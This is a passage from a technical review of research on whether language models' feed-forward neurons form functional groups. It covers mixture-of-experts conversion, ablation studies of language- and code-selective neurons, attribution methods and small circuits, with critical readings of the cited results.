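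The most useful control used BERT-Large on six of the tasks. Compared with dense fine-tuning, running the highest-scoring clusters raised the average by 0.92 points, running the highest-scoring random groups lowered it by 0.11, and running the lowest-scoring clusters lowered it by 0.48. So the gain depended on both how neurons were grouped and which groups ran. It was also small, and about three quarters of it came from two tasks. On one of these, the score rose by 2.3 points, but the standard deviation across three runs was about 1.6.

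A larger improvement, on six small tasks learned together, is less convincing. T5-Base improved from 65.7% to 73.3%, but 4.8 of the 7.6 points came from one task, where the dense model scored 35% and the converted model scored 63%.

Qiu and colleagues then checked whether the groups matter during fine-tuning or afterwards. When they fine-tuned with groups and merged them back into a dense layer, the model kept the whole gain. When they fine-tuned the dense model and introduced groups only for testing, its average score barely moved, from 72.12 to 72.14. They think the groups help during fine-tuning because the skipped neurons would otherwise interfere with learning the new task. Once trained, the model works equally well whether or not it runs the clusters as separate groups.

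### Gated models

These results may not carry over to gated models, where a skipped group would nearly always have contributed to the output. Even for BERT-Large, which has a smooth activation function but no gating, Zhang, Lin and colleagues first replaced that function with ReLU and trained the model for another 400 steps. The converted model kept 97% of its performance using 30% to 40% of its neurons.

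Gated neurons also have two sets of input weights, so researchers must choose which to cluster. *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2023) uses the gate weights. *LLaMA-MoE* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) used the other set to convert LLaMA-2 7B, and the resulting clusters performed worse than a random split.

That comparison involved a lot of further training. Zhu and colleagues describe the clustered model's performance as "much lower" and stopped training it after 15 billion tokens, while they trained their final models, built from random splits, on 200 billion. They suggest that a ready-made grouping adds a bias that makes recovery harder, because the router and the experts have to learn together. The result shows that the random split was the better starting point for training, but it is weak evidence about which split better described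 the original layer. It still influenced later work such as *DIVE into MoE* (2025), which adopts the random split as its baseline because of that split's reported performance.

Later methods use activations to group neurons and do better before any retraining. *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis* (2025) describes CMoE, which puts frequently active neurons in shared experts that run on every token and clusters the rest by co-activation. Giving earlier conversions of Llama-2 7B a better router raised their MMLU scores by 2 to 6 points, and switching to CMoE's groups added another 5 to 7 points. Without training, CMoE scored 42.5%, compared with 38.0% for *LLaMA-MoE v2* (2024), which assigns neurons to experts by their estimated importance for different clusters of inputs and then trains the model further. But the gain of 5 to 7 points combines the effects of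 clustering and shared experts, and running the most frequently active neurons on every token would probably help even if the remaining neurons were grouped at random.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *ExpertWeaver*, with 64 groups per layer. They recorded each neuron's average gate value on a few texts from each of more than 40 tasks. They then put the most active neurons in shared experts, clustered the others, and used average gate weights as the router. They also tried keeping individual neurons with the largest gate values, without groups. The table compares the two methods on the same five tests, without retraining.

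| What runs on each token | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 72.8 | 75.2 |
| 50% of neurons, chosen one by one | 68.2 | 72.9 |
| 75% of neurons, chosen in groups | 60.4 | 67.0 |

Running three quarters of the neurons in groups hurt performance more than running half of them chosen individually. Part of the gap is because the router has to predict what a group will do, whereas the one-by-one method uses the actual gate values. An ideal choice of groups would separate the router's effect from that of grouping itself. Zhao and colleagues' method still beat CMoE, which scored 57.2 on Llama 3, so these results are good for conversion without training. They suggest that much of the sparsity in gated models belongs to individual neurons rather than to the kind of blocks these methods find.

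The remaining performance may depend little on how the router chooses groups. The shared experts, which run on every token, take up between 20% and 70% of a layer, depending on how specialised its neurons are. At the upper limit, 45 of the 48 groups that run are shared, and the router picks only the other three.

### Learning the groups

Clustering by inputs or activations ignores the output vectors. *DOT-MoE* (Bamba, Chavan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by learning the groups from their effect on the model's predictions.

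Each neuron has an adjustable score for every group. The algorithm turns these scores into fractional memberships, rescaling them repeatedly until each neuron's memberships add up to 1 and each group's add up to 128. It then rounds them so every neuron belongs to one group. The original weights stay frozen while training adjusts the scores and the router together, mainly to keep the converted model's predictions close to the dense model's.

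In tests on single layers of LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3, groups built by earlier methods, including random splits and activation clusters, had 2 to 41 times the squared error of the learned groups. Bamba and colleagues report that converted models kept 90% of the dense models' performance with half of their parameters active, which means about a quarter of the feed-forward neurons were active. On LLaMA-2 7B, DOT-MoE reached a perplexity of 7.99 (lower is better), compared with 9.84 for the best method that permanently removes whole components. This suggests that choosing different neurons for different tokens helps. *Spectral-MoE* (2026) treats CMoE and DOT-MoE as the best current methods of their kinds, though it used its own version of DOT-MoE because no public code was available.

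Gated models can therefore run on a minority of their neurons, in predictable groups, with some loss of performance. But a learned grouping is weaker evidence of existing structure than a simple clustering that works equally well, because a search over so many possible groupings can exploit chance patterns, as with the trained masks discussed earlier. Learning groups in the same way for a layer with shuffled weights would show how much of the success depends on what the model learned.

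### When training creates the groups

If training can change the original weights, even a perfect conversion may reveal nothing about the dense model. Zhu and colleagues started from random groups of LLaMA-2's neurons and a new router, so the groups had no planned specialities. After 200 billion tokens of training, the deeper layers sent different kinds of text to different experts, and code from GitHub used similar experts to scientific papers and StackExchange posts. Training probably created these specialities, since a group that trains mainly on the tokens it receives will adapt to them. They are therefore weak evidence that LLaMA-2 already contained a coding module.

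Retraining can still provide indirect evidence if a model recovers faster from one starting point than from another. Over the first 20 billion tokens, Zhao and colleagues' model had a consistently lower training loss than models with a random or LLaMA-MoE starting point. Its groups evidently preserved more of what the dense model had learned, although its shared experts may explain much of the difference.

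Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, replaced the original neurons altogether, training new layers to imitate the middle feed-forward layer of three small language models. Some of the imitations were dense, and others were mixtures with 10,000 or 100,000 experts of one neuron each, plus a shared block. For two of the models, a mixture could match a dense imitation while using one-eighth as many active neurons. When the inputs were random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, the mixtures had little or no advantage.

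The random inputs are a good null model, and they show that the structure of real inputs makes sparse computation possible, but not that the original layer is organised into groups. In an example from Boix-Adsera, every input is one of d perpendicular vectors and the layer copies its input. A mixture with one single-neuron expert for each vector can do this with one active neuron, while a dense layer needs at least d. Copying a vector has no separate parts worth calling modules, yet the layer converts perfectly to a mixture because the inputs are sparse.

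### Predictable groups with arbitrary boundaries

If a conversion worked perfectly with frozen weights and simple clusters, the computation for each token would be concentrated in a few blocks that a router can predict. But the boundaries between those blocks could still be arbitrary.

Suppose a layer's neurons have input directions spread evenly around a circle, and each neuron fires only when the input points within 20 degrees of its own direction. If the circle is divided into eight 45-degree arcs and the neurons in each arc form a group, all the neurons active on any input lie in the two arcs whose centres are nearest to the input's direction. A simple router can therefore skip the other six groups without any loss. Moving every boundary by 10 degrees would produce different groups that work just as well, and nothing in the original layer marks either set of arcs as units.

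A router's choice of a group also doesn't show what the group does. Zhang, Lin and colleagues' ideal choice ranks groups by total activation, so it could select the two French neurons from the made-up layer whenever the text is French, even though their outputs cancel exactly. The removal test is still needed to find out whether a group has its own function.

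## Disabling the groups tied to a task, subject or language

The most direct removal test starts with a function people can name, such as writing French. A researcher finds the neurons that respond selectively to French, disables them all at once, and compares the damage to the model's French with two controls. The damage to other functions shows whether the neurons matter only for French. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons shows how much harm any loss of that size would do.

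### Reading a damage matrix

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran this test on languages. For each neuron, they measured the share of tokens in language k on which its gate was positive. They rescaled these shares to add up to 1, giving p′ₖ, and calculated the entropy

H = −Σₖ p′ₖ log p′ₖ

Entropy is low when a neuron is active mainly in one or two languages. With seven languages, H is about 1.95 for a neuron equally active in all of them, and about 1.23 for one active on 60% of French tokens and 5% of tokens in each other language. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out any that were rarely active. In LLaMA-2 70B, this gave 5,000 to 6,000 neurons for most languages but only 836 for English.

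They then set one language's neurons to zero and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers to open questions from 1 to 10. With its Chinese neurons off, the model answered one question written in simplified characters with a mix of traditional characters and English. The table shows how far the average grade fell for three of the languages. A table with a row for each disabled group and a column for each function tested is called a damage matrix.

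| Neurons disabled | Chinese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| French | 0.61 | 1.69 | 1.22 |
| Spanish | 0.79 | 1.62 | 1.50 |
| Random | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.16 |

If each group supported only its own language, the diagonal would hold large numbers and the other cells would be close to zero. Chinese and French come fairly close to a double dissociation, since disabling either group harmed its own language almost three times as much as the other. French and Spanish do not, since disabling the Spanish neurons lowered the French grade more than the Spanish one. Testing only Chinese and French would have made the French neurons look much more specific than they are, because a damage matrix shows specificity only among the functions tested.

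Disabling random neurons is a weak control, because most neurons do little on any given token. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling 1.1% of a model's neurons, chosen for their link to grammar, changed the grammatical category of the next word 41.2% of the time, compared with about 3.6% for random sets of the same size. This shows that the chosen neurons matter, but not that they are specific to grammar, since any damage that changes the predicted word will often change its category too. Random sets also differ from each other, so it helps to draw several. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) uses five.

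### What to put in a neuron's place

Disabling a neuron means replacing its activation with another value, and the choice of value can affect the result as much as the choice of neuron. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama separate two kinds of damage. The model loses the information the neuron was providing, and the replacement value may also be so unusual that it disrupts later layers. Only the damage from lost information is evidence of the neuron's function.

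They measured the difference by disabling a random half of the neurons in attention layers. Mistral 7B normally predicted 60% of next tokens correctly. Accuracy fell to 51% when they fixed each disabled neuron at its most common value, 50% at its average and 48% at zero. It fell to between 18% and 27% when they replaced the neurons' values with activations recorded on random or unrelated text. They disabled the same neurons each time, so the replacement values caused much of the damage in the last case.

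Replacing neurons' activations can even push the model towards a wrong answer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of similar prompts with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They used attribution to find the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for one task. Then, while the model worked on a different task, they replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from the other prompt in the pair.

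The table compares this replacement with using the average or zero instead in Qwen2.5-32B. It shows the percentage points of accuracy lost on other tasks in the same area, with the loss on tasks in different areas in brackets.

| Area | Value from the other prompt | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
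| Physical reasoning | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

Neurons mattered more within their own area with every replacement, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the replacement. Silencing neurons that seem to account for a third of the model's formal reasoning lowered its score by only 6 to 8 points.

Setting neurons to zero is a weak test of specificity when researchers chose those neurons for their selectivity. A neuron that is nearly inactive on English text already outputs about zero there, so setting it to zero can hardly harm English. The off-diagonal cells, which measure the harm to other languages, will therefore be small almost automatically, and the useful evidence is the harm to each group's own language, on the diagonal.

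### Specialised neurons in T5

Zhang and colleagues examined 576 narrow functions in T5, each a yes-or-no question about a set of sentences. Of these, 529 involved telling apart two senses of a word, 39 involved telling true statements from false ones about one kind of fact, and 8 were language tasks such as judging sentiment.

To score a neuron, Zhang and colleagues ranked the sentences by its highest activation on any token and calculated the average precision of the ranking. This measure takes the share of sentences so far that are "yes" at each "yes" sentence in the ranking, then averages these shares. If the "yes" sentences are first and third out of four, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 2 ≈ 0.83. The researchers also tried the reverse ranking and kept the better score, so 0.5 means the neuron is useless for the question and 1 means its activation separates "yes" from "no" sentences perfectly.

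For each narrow function, they marked the best 1% of neurons in each layer. They then divided each layer into 16 groups with the MoEfication method and counted the marked neurons in each group. If a layer has N neurons, K of them marked, and the marked ones are scattered at random, the chance that a group of n neurons contains exactly r of them is

P(r) = C(K, r) × C(N − K, n − r) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the chance of being dealt a certain number of hearts in a hand of cards. Zhang and colleagues added up each group's counts over all the narrow functions of one type, and called the group functional if a total that high had less than a 0.1% chance of occurring at random.

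| Type of function | Functional groups, clustered | Functional groups, random | Marked neurons in functional clusters, relative to an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 33.8% | 25.2% | 2.0× |
| Facts | 21.4% | 6.1% | 2.7× |
| Tasks | 12.0% | 0.7% | 3.3× |

Random groups pass so often for word senses because the test wrongly treats the 529 counts as independent. Suppose a layer has 3,200 neurons in groups of 200, with 32 neurons marked for each function. A group's counts should add up to about 1,058 by chance, and the test passes it at 1,155. Overlap between the word senses' neurons can easily produce that 9% excess. For the 8 tasks, the expected total is 16 and the group needs about 30 to pass, which is much harder to reach by chance.

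The clustered groups beat the random ones for every type of function, but the clustering method makes this result likely. MoEfication groups neurons that respond to similar inputs, and the selectivity score also depends only on what a neuron responds to. Neurons that fire on the same sentences will therefore get similar scores and be put in the same group, whether or not they work together.

### Do the neurons in a group cooperate?

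Zhang and colleagues obtained better evidence by disrupting the groups. They divided each layer into 96 smaller groups and ranked them by their neurons' scores on four tasks. They added random noise with a variance of 4 to the activations of the top-ranked groups in the last four layers they studied. Disrupting 10% of the groups in those layers, or about 3% of all groups, cut average accuracy by nearly 30%, leaving the model no better than guessing.

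They also added noise to equal numbers of neurons with the highest individual scores. When they disrupted more than 6% of the neurons, disrupting whole groups did more harm than disrupting the individually top-scoring neurons, including on five tasks they had not used for the ranking. They conclude that the neurons in a group cooperate.

The comparison is sensible, but redundancy would produce the same result even if the neurons in a group do not cooperate in any interesting sense. If a layer has several near-copies of each useful neuron, picking neurons by their individual scores can miss some of the copies, while disrupting a whole group affects them all. *Hedonic Neurons* found that neurons that fire alike do tend to be redundant, at least in fine-tuned models.

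The directions of the output vectors could also explain the difference. Noise εᵢ in each neuron adds Σ εᵢvᵢ to the layer's output. Along a direction d of length 1, this noise has a variance of

4 Σᵢ (vᵢ · d)²

If 100 output vectors of length 1 all point along d, the noise along d has a variance of 400, so its typical size is 20. If the vectors are perpendicular to each other, the noise has a typical size of only 2 in each of 100 directions. Disrupting a group with aligned output vectors can therefore badly damage whatever later layers read from that direction, even if each neuron works independently.

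Showing that the neurons cooperate would require comparing the damage from disrupting them jointly with the damage from disrupting them separately. Adding noise to randomly chosen clusters would also help, since the random control here used individual neurons.

The experiment also does not show that the groups are specific to anything. All nine datasets were language tasks, and Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the noise also damaged the model's knowledge of word senses or facts. It may have, since some neurons scored well on both facts and tasks. The effect was much smaller in Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model. When they fine-tuned it without the experts linked to a task, average accuracy fell from 73.2% to 72.8%.

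### When the groups form

Zhang and colleagues also trained a T5 model from scratch for 200,000 steps and saved a copy every 5,000. They applied the groups found in the final copy to all the earlier ones. For each narrow function, they ranked the groups by average score and measured how closely the rankings in consecutive copies matched. The correlation reached 0.9 after about 15% of training, while the rankings of individual neurons took until about 75% to settle. They infer that the model first builds a coarse modular structure and then learns what each neuron does.

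Part of this gap comes from averaging. Suppose a neuron's score is the sum of a lasting part and an equally variable random part that changes from one copy to the next. The correlation between consecutive copies is then 0.5. It is the same for the average scores of random groups of 200 neurons, because averaging shrinks the lasting and random differences equally. But neurons in the same cluster resemble each other, so averaging their scores preserves more of the lasting part. If a tenth of the lasting variation is between clusters, the correlation for clusters of 200 neurons is about 0.95.

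Even if the model did not learn the coarse structure first, clusters would therefore settle before both individual neurons and random groups, as Zhang and colleagues observed. The result still suggests that neurons in the same final group had something in common early in training.

A copy can also closely match the previous one without matching the finished model. There are 34 more copies after the 15% mark. If each correlated at exactly 0.9 with the one before and the changes were independent, the last copy's group ranking would correlate at only 0.03 with the ranking at 15%. The true figure is surely much higher because the correlations kept rising, but comparing each copy with the final one would have been a more direct test.

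### Strong groups for languages and code

The largest effects so far come from Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*. They studied three models with 939,008 feed-forward neurons in total, and compared four broad school subjects with four kinds of text: English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. If M is a neuron's average absolute activation on each kind of text, its selectivity for kind d is

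share of d = M on d / sum of M over all four kinds

A neuron with no preference has a share of 25% for each of the four kinds. To pass 60% for one kind, a neuron must be more than 4.5 times as active on it as on the average of the other three. No neuron in any of the models passed 60% for a school subject, but a small percentage did for languages and code.

For each kind of text, Armstrong and colleagues zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest share, excluding always-on neurons. The table shows how much more the loss rose than when they zeroed a random 2%.

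| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons above 60% for a language or code | 1.14% | 0.65% | 0.84% |
| Rise in loss on the group's own text (nats) | 1.82 | 2.19 | 3.37 |
| Rise in loss on the other texts (nats) | −0.01 | −0.06 | 0.01 |

When the loss rises by 3.37 nats, the model typically gives the correct token 1/29 of its former probability. Disabling the Chinese group in Mistral had the most extreme effect, raising the loss by 8.58 nats on Chinese and only 0.013 on English.

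The bottom row is less impressive than it looks, because the neurons were chosen for their low activity on the other texts. The language groups share almost no neurons, but this largely follows from the selection, since a neuron can't have most of its activity on each of two languages. The groups for school subjects hardly overlap either. The damage to each group's own text is the strong result, because the selection doesn't guarantee it.

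Armstrong and colleagues give two incompatible figures for how concentrated the damage is. They state in their list of contributions that the top 2% of neurons account for about 94% of the maximum damage across all languages and models, but they report an average of 72% in their results section. For Chinese in Mistral, disabling the top 2% caused 8.58 nats of damage, which is 95% of the 9.03 nats at which the damage levelled off. The 94% figure therefore seems close to the best case, and 72% is the figure to use for the average.

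### Code neurons and mathematics

The group for code also mattered for tasks other than coding. Armstrong and colleagues gave the models 150 arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K test. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Neurons disabled | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
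| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Disabling the code neurons lowered scores by 16 to 24 points more than disabling random ones. With 150 problems, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the loss is large in all three models. Qwen scored higher with random neurons disabled than with none, presumably by chance. Using this raised score as the baseline increases Qwen's estimated loss from 12.0 points to 17.3, although Armstrong and colleagues say it makes the estimate conservative. They also drew only one random set for each comparison, so an unrepresentative set would affect every result that uses it.

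Disabling the code neurons also damaged mathematics, but the damage matrix for code looked almost perfectly diagonal because it had no column for mathematics. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning relies on the code neurons. These neurons might instead handle the digits and symbols that appear in both code and mathematics, in which case the reasoning itself might be intact. Han and colleagues likewise found that mathematics and code tasks share many more neurons than tasks from different areas do.

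### What a probe can read but ablation cannot isolate

The results for school subjects were very different, even though the models clearly represent them. Armstrong and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify a question's subject from a model's activations, and it was over 85% accurate. Yet 99% of neurons had a share below 39% for every subject, compared with the 25% expected of a neuron with no preference.

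This is possible because a probe can add up tiny hints from thousands of neurons. Suppose each of n neurons is slightly more active on biology than on physics, by a fraction δ of its normal variation, and the neurons vary independently. The best linear probe then has an accuracy of

Φ(δ√n / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With δ = 0.05, one neuron gives an accuracy of 51%, barely better than guessing, but 2,000 neurons give 87%. No small set of neurons holds the information, so there is nothing for a researcher to remove. A probe also can't show whether the model uses the information at all.

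Still, Armstrong and colleagues go too far in calling the damage matrices for subjects flat. Disabling a subject's neurons cost 12 to 18 percentage points on that subject, after subtracting the effect of random neurons, and 3 to 8 points on the others. They also state that the ratio between the two never exceeded 2.4, which does not fit their own ranges. The model with the lowest average damage to other subjects, 3.1 points, must have lost at least 12.1 points on the diagonal, for a ratio of at least 3.9. They point out that the group for elementary science harmed every subject, and that the other rows show no consistent diagonal. I'd read this as weak specificity, rather than none. *(See the note on averaging below for why the measure may understate it.)*

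Averaging activations over whole texts can hide neurons that are selective for a subject. For example, a neuron might normally have an activation of 0.05 but reach 5 on the word "mitochondria", which makes up one in 500 tokens of biomedical text. Its average would be about 0.06 on biomedical text and 0.05 elsewhere, so its share would be only 29%, even though it responds strongly only to that word. A neuron with the same background activation that reaches 5 on a tenth of Chinese tokens, and on nothing else, would have a share of 78%. A Chinese neuron can fire on any token of a Chinese text, while most words in a biology question could appear in any text. Some of the contrast between languages and subjects may therefore come from the measure.

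### Neurons that respond to a language without being needed for it

Even for languages, a neuron that responds selectively may not be necessary. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, disabled neurons in LLaMA-2 7B and gave it multiple-choice tests in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. They chose the neurons using Tang and colleagues' entropy method, their own method, or at random. Each column of the table shows accuracy in a language after disabling the neurons chosen for that language.

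| Method | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neurons disabled | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Entropy | 45.8% | 34.1% | 38.3% |
| Random | 42.5% | 31.7% | 36.0% |
| CRANE | 34.8% | 33.1% | 22.3% |

The neurons chosen by entropy did less harm than random ones in all three languages. CRANE starts from the model's prediction instead. It passes the prediction's score backwards through the network, dividing it among the neurons that contributed. It then picks neurons whose contributions in one language are concentrated in a few large values, as measured by kurtosis:

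kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Here R is the neuron's contribution on one input, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its contributions.

CRANE's Vietnamese neurons were clearly necessary, since disabling them left the model at about the level of guessing in Vietnamese. Disabling them also lowered its scores by 10.6 points in English and 6.5 in Chinese, so Le and Li describe the neurons as selective but not exclusive. They also write that CRANE beat both baselines in every setting. For Chinese, however, disabling CRANE's neurons did less harm than disabling random ones.

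These results seem to conflict with the enormous damage that Armstrong and colleagues caused by disabling neurons also chosen by activation. One likely reason is that predicting Chinese text means choosing among thousands of Chinese tokens, while a multiple-choice test only requires picking an answer. Tang and colleagues found most language-specific neurons in the first and last few layers. Armstrong and colleagues found Spanish and Chinese neurons mainly in the last layers, and in *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues also found clusters in deeper layers across 21 languages. Neurons in the later layers could be essential for writing a language but matter much less for understanding a question.

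This can't be the whole explanation, because disabling the entropy neurons also made little difference when Le and Li had a chat version of the model write open-ended answers. The size of the groups may matter too. Armstrong and colleagues disabled 2% of all neurons for each language, while Tang and colleagues' groups in LLaMA-2 70B contained less than 0.3%.

### Does the training data explain the difference?

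Armstrong and colleagues argue that separate groups form "where and only where" the training data was divided at the level of tokens. Chinese and English text use mostly different tokens, so training on one should leave many of the other's neurons unchanged. Biology and physics questions share most of their words, so training on either keeps updating the same neurons.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not train any models in their experiments. Languages and subjects also differ in more than their tokens, and the researchers measured damage as loss for languages but as accuracy for subjects. A more direct test would be to train two models on the same text, but give one of them a separate copy of every token to use in biology text. If the explanation is right, only that model should develop a strong biology group.

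They offer one piece of indirect evidence. Compared with disabling random neurons, disabling Chinese neurons changed mathematics scores by +0.7 points in Mistral, −1.3 in Qwen and −10.0 in Llama. They write that this matches the presumed amount of Chinese mathematics in each model's training data. But Qwen comes from Alibaba, a Chinese company, so its data probably contains the most Chinese mathematics, and its score barely changed.

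In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) give better support for the role of tokens. They rewrote Hindi and other languages in the Latin alphabet and looked for language-specific neurons again. The new sets usually had an overlap below 0.3 with the original sets, where 1 would mean identical sets, and almost no overlap with the English set. Shuffling the words of each sentence changed the sets much less. Many "Hindi neurons" therefore seem to respond to the written form of Hindi rather than to the language. These results show what activates the neurons after training, but not why training produced them.

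The "only where" part of the claim is harder to defend. Han and colleagues' physical and social reasoning tasks are both in everyday English, yet they depend on partly different neurons. Across six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, replacing the neurons for a physical reasoning task lowered scores by 16.0 points on other physical tasks and 4.1 on tasks from other areas. For social reasoning, the losses were 7.9 and 2.0, though this difference was not statistically significant. Across all four areas, the losses were 25.9 and 2.5.

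Similar wording might explain part of this, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. To check, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the best of these groupings matched the four areas with a score of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for grouping by shared neurons. This makes it less likely that wording explains the whole result, although the similarity measures are based on meaning and may miss a shared format. Han and colleagues also used larger models than Armstrong and colleagues and chose neurons by attribution, so it is unclear whether model size or method explains the different results.

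All these experiments can find only divisions that match a list of functions people drew up. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) takes its list from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Targeted damage produced distinct language problems in the models, but the profiles were highly entangled. The models may have no clean divisions, or they may have divisions that do not match human symptoms. A damage matrix whose columns are human categories would look much the same in either case.

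## Groups found by their effect on predictions

Researchers can also start from the model's predictions instead of a list of named functions. They estimate which neurons influenced each prediction and group neurons that influence the same predictions. They can then look for each group's function.

### Estimating influence with gradients

Removing a neuron is the direct way to measure its influence, but Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, and testing each one separately would take that many runs per prediction. Attribution estimates all the effects at once from gradients. If a is a neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's top prediction, then

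attribution = |a × ∂log p/∂a|

The derivative is the rate at which log p changes with the activation. Multiplying it by a estimates how much log p would fall if the activation were set to zero. For example, if a = 2 and the derivative is 0.3, setting the activation to zero should lower log p by about 0.6, which would cut p to 55% of its former value.

The neuron adds av to the residual stream, where v is its output vector. Its attribution can therefore also be written as |a (v · g)|, where g is the gradient of log p with respect to the layer's output. So attribution depends on both how active the neuron is and whether its output points in a direction that affects the prediction, while co-activation depends only on activity.

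Attribution assumes that the derivative stays constant as the activation falls to zero, which isn't always true. In an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the output is 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ and x is 1. Setting x to zero lowers the output by 0.993, but the derivative at x = 1 is only 0.034, so attribution underestimates the effect about thirtyfold. This problem is called saturation, and *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) addresses it by using gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. *AtP* (2024) describes a different failure. A neuron's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers can have opposite signs, and if the two estimates nearly cancel, an important neuron can score close to zero.

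Attribution can also give high scores to neurons that have no combined effect. In the made-up layer, the outputs of the two French neurons cancel exactly, but both neurons would have equally high attributions because the score does not depend on sign.

### A circuit for subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues applied attribution to a task they had chosen in advance. Llama 3.1 8B had to continue phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" with the correct form of a verb. The researchers scored the model by m, the logit of the correct form minus the logit of the incorrect one, and measured how much of this score a set of neurons preserved:

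faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Faithfulness is (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)), where m is a model's score, M is the full model, C is the model with only the chosen neurons working normally, and ∅ is the model with every neuron fixed at its average activation. Completeness uses the same formula but disables the chosen neurons and keeps the rest. For example, if M scores 5, ∅ scores 1, the chosen neurons alone score 4.8, and the remaining neurons alone score 1.2, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1, meaning the chosen neurons are sufficient, and a completeness of 0, meaning they are necessary.

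About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect values on both measures. A neuron that appears at two token positions is counted twice. The researchers found the neurons using 300 sentence pairs for each of four templates and tested them on 40 new pairs from the same template, so the result may not hold for agreement in ordinary text.

The circuit was small partly because it was found with a better attribution method, RelP. When calculating gradients, RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers and halves the gradient wherever two quantities are multiplied, as in a gated neuron. Without the halving, g and u would each get an attribution of gu for an output gu, adding up to twice the output. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for the method it replaced, and usually found better neurons.

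A hundred neurons that influence the same choice don't all have the same function. In sentences with a phrase between subject and verb, the important neurons at the subject and the following preposition were generally in the middle layers and responded to whether the subject was plural. The important neurons at the last word were mostly in the final layers and related to the form of the verb.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, divide a circuit like this into smaller groups automatically. For each neuron, they calculate how much each word of the prompt contributed to its activation and how much it contributed to each likely next token. If r is the similarity between two neurons' inputs and s the similarity between their effects, with negative values set to zero, their combined similarity is

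2rs / (r + s)

This harmonic mean is high only when both parts are high. The two French neurons would have r = 1 and s = 0, so their similarity would be zero. On questions about state capitals, only 0.1% of the pairs within the 16 resulting groups had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for k-means. The groups were still not well separated. Their silhouette score was 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, where scores near zero indicate overlapping clusters.

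Some of the groups nevertheless had effects that matched their descriptions. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Disabling a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Disabling most of the other groups had little effect on the top predictions.

### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a group that is better understood. They also started from a chosen task, but selected neurons by their output vectors rather than by gradients. They first learned a small subspace of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream that carries the answer to an addition problem. Copying the contents of this subspace from one prompt to another makes the model give the first prompt's answer. They then measured how much of each output vector in layer 18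 lies in the subspace:

ω = ‖Rv‖ / ‖v‖

where R projects a vector onto the subspace. For addition, the subspace had 16 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector would have ω of about √(16/4,096) ≈ 0.06. Only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons exceeded 0.4, a threshold the researchers chose by eye.

The model also uses these neurons to count months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. The table shows accuracy for ordinary addition and for counting forward by up to one full cycle.

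| Task | Full model | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

The 28 neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution to these tasks. But all four tasks involve addition, so the table doesn't show whether removing the neurons would also harm unrelated abilities.

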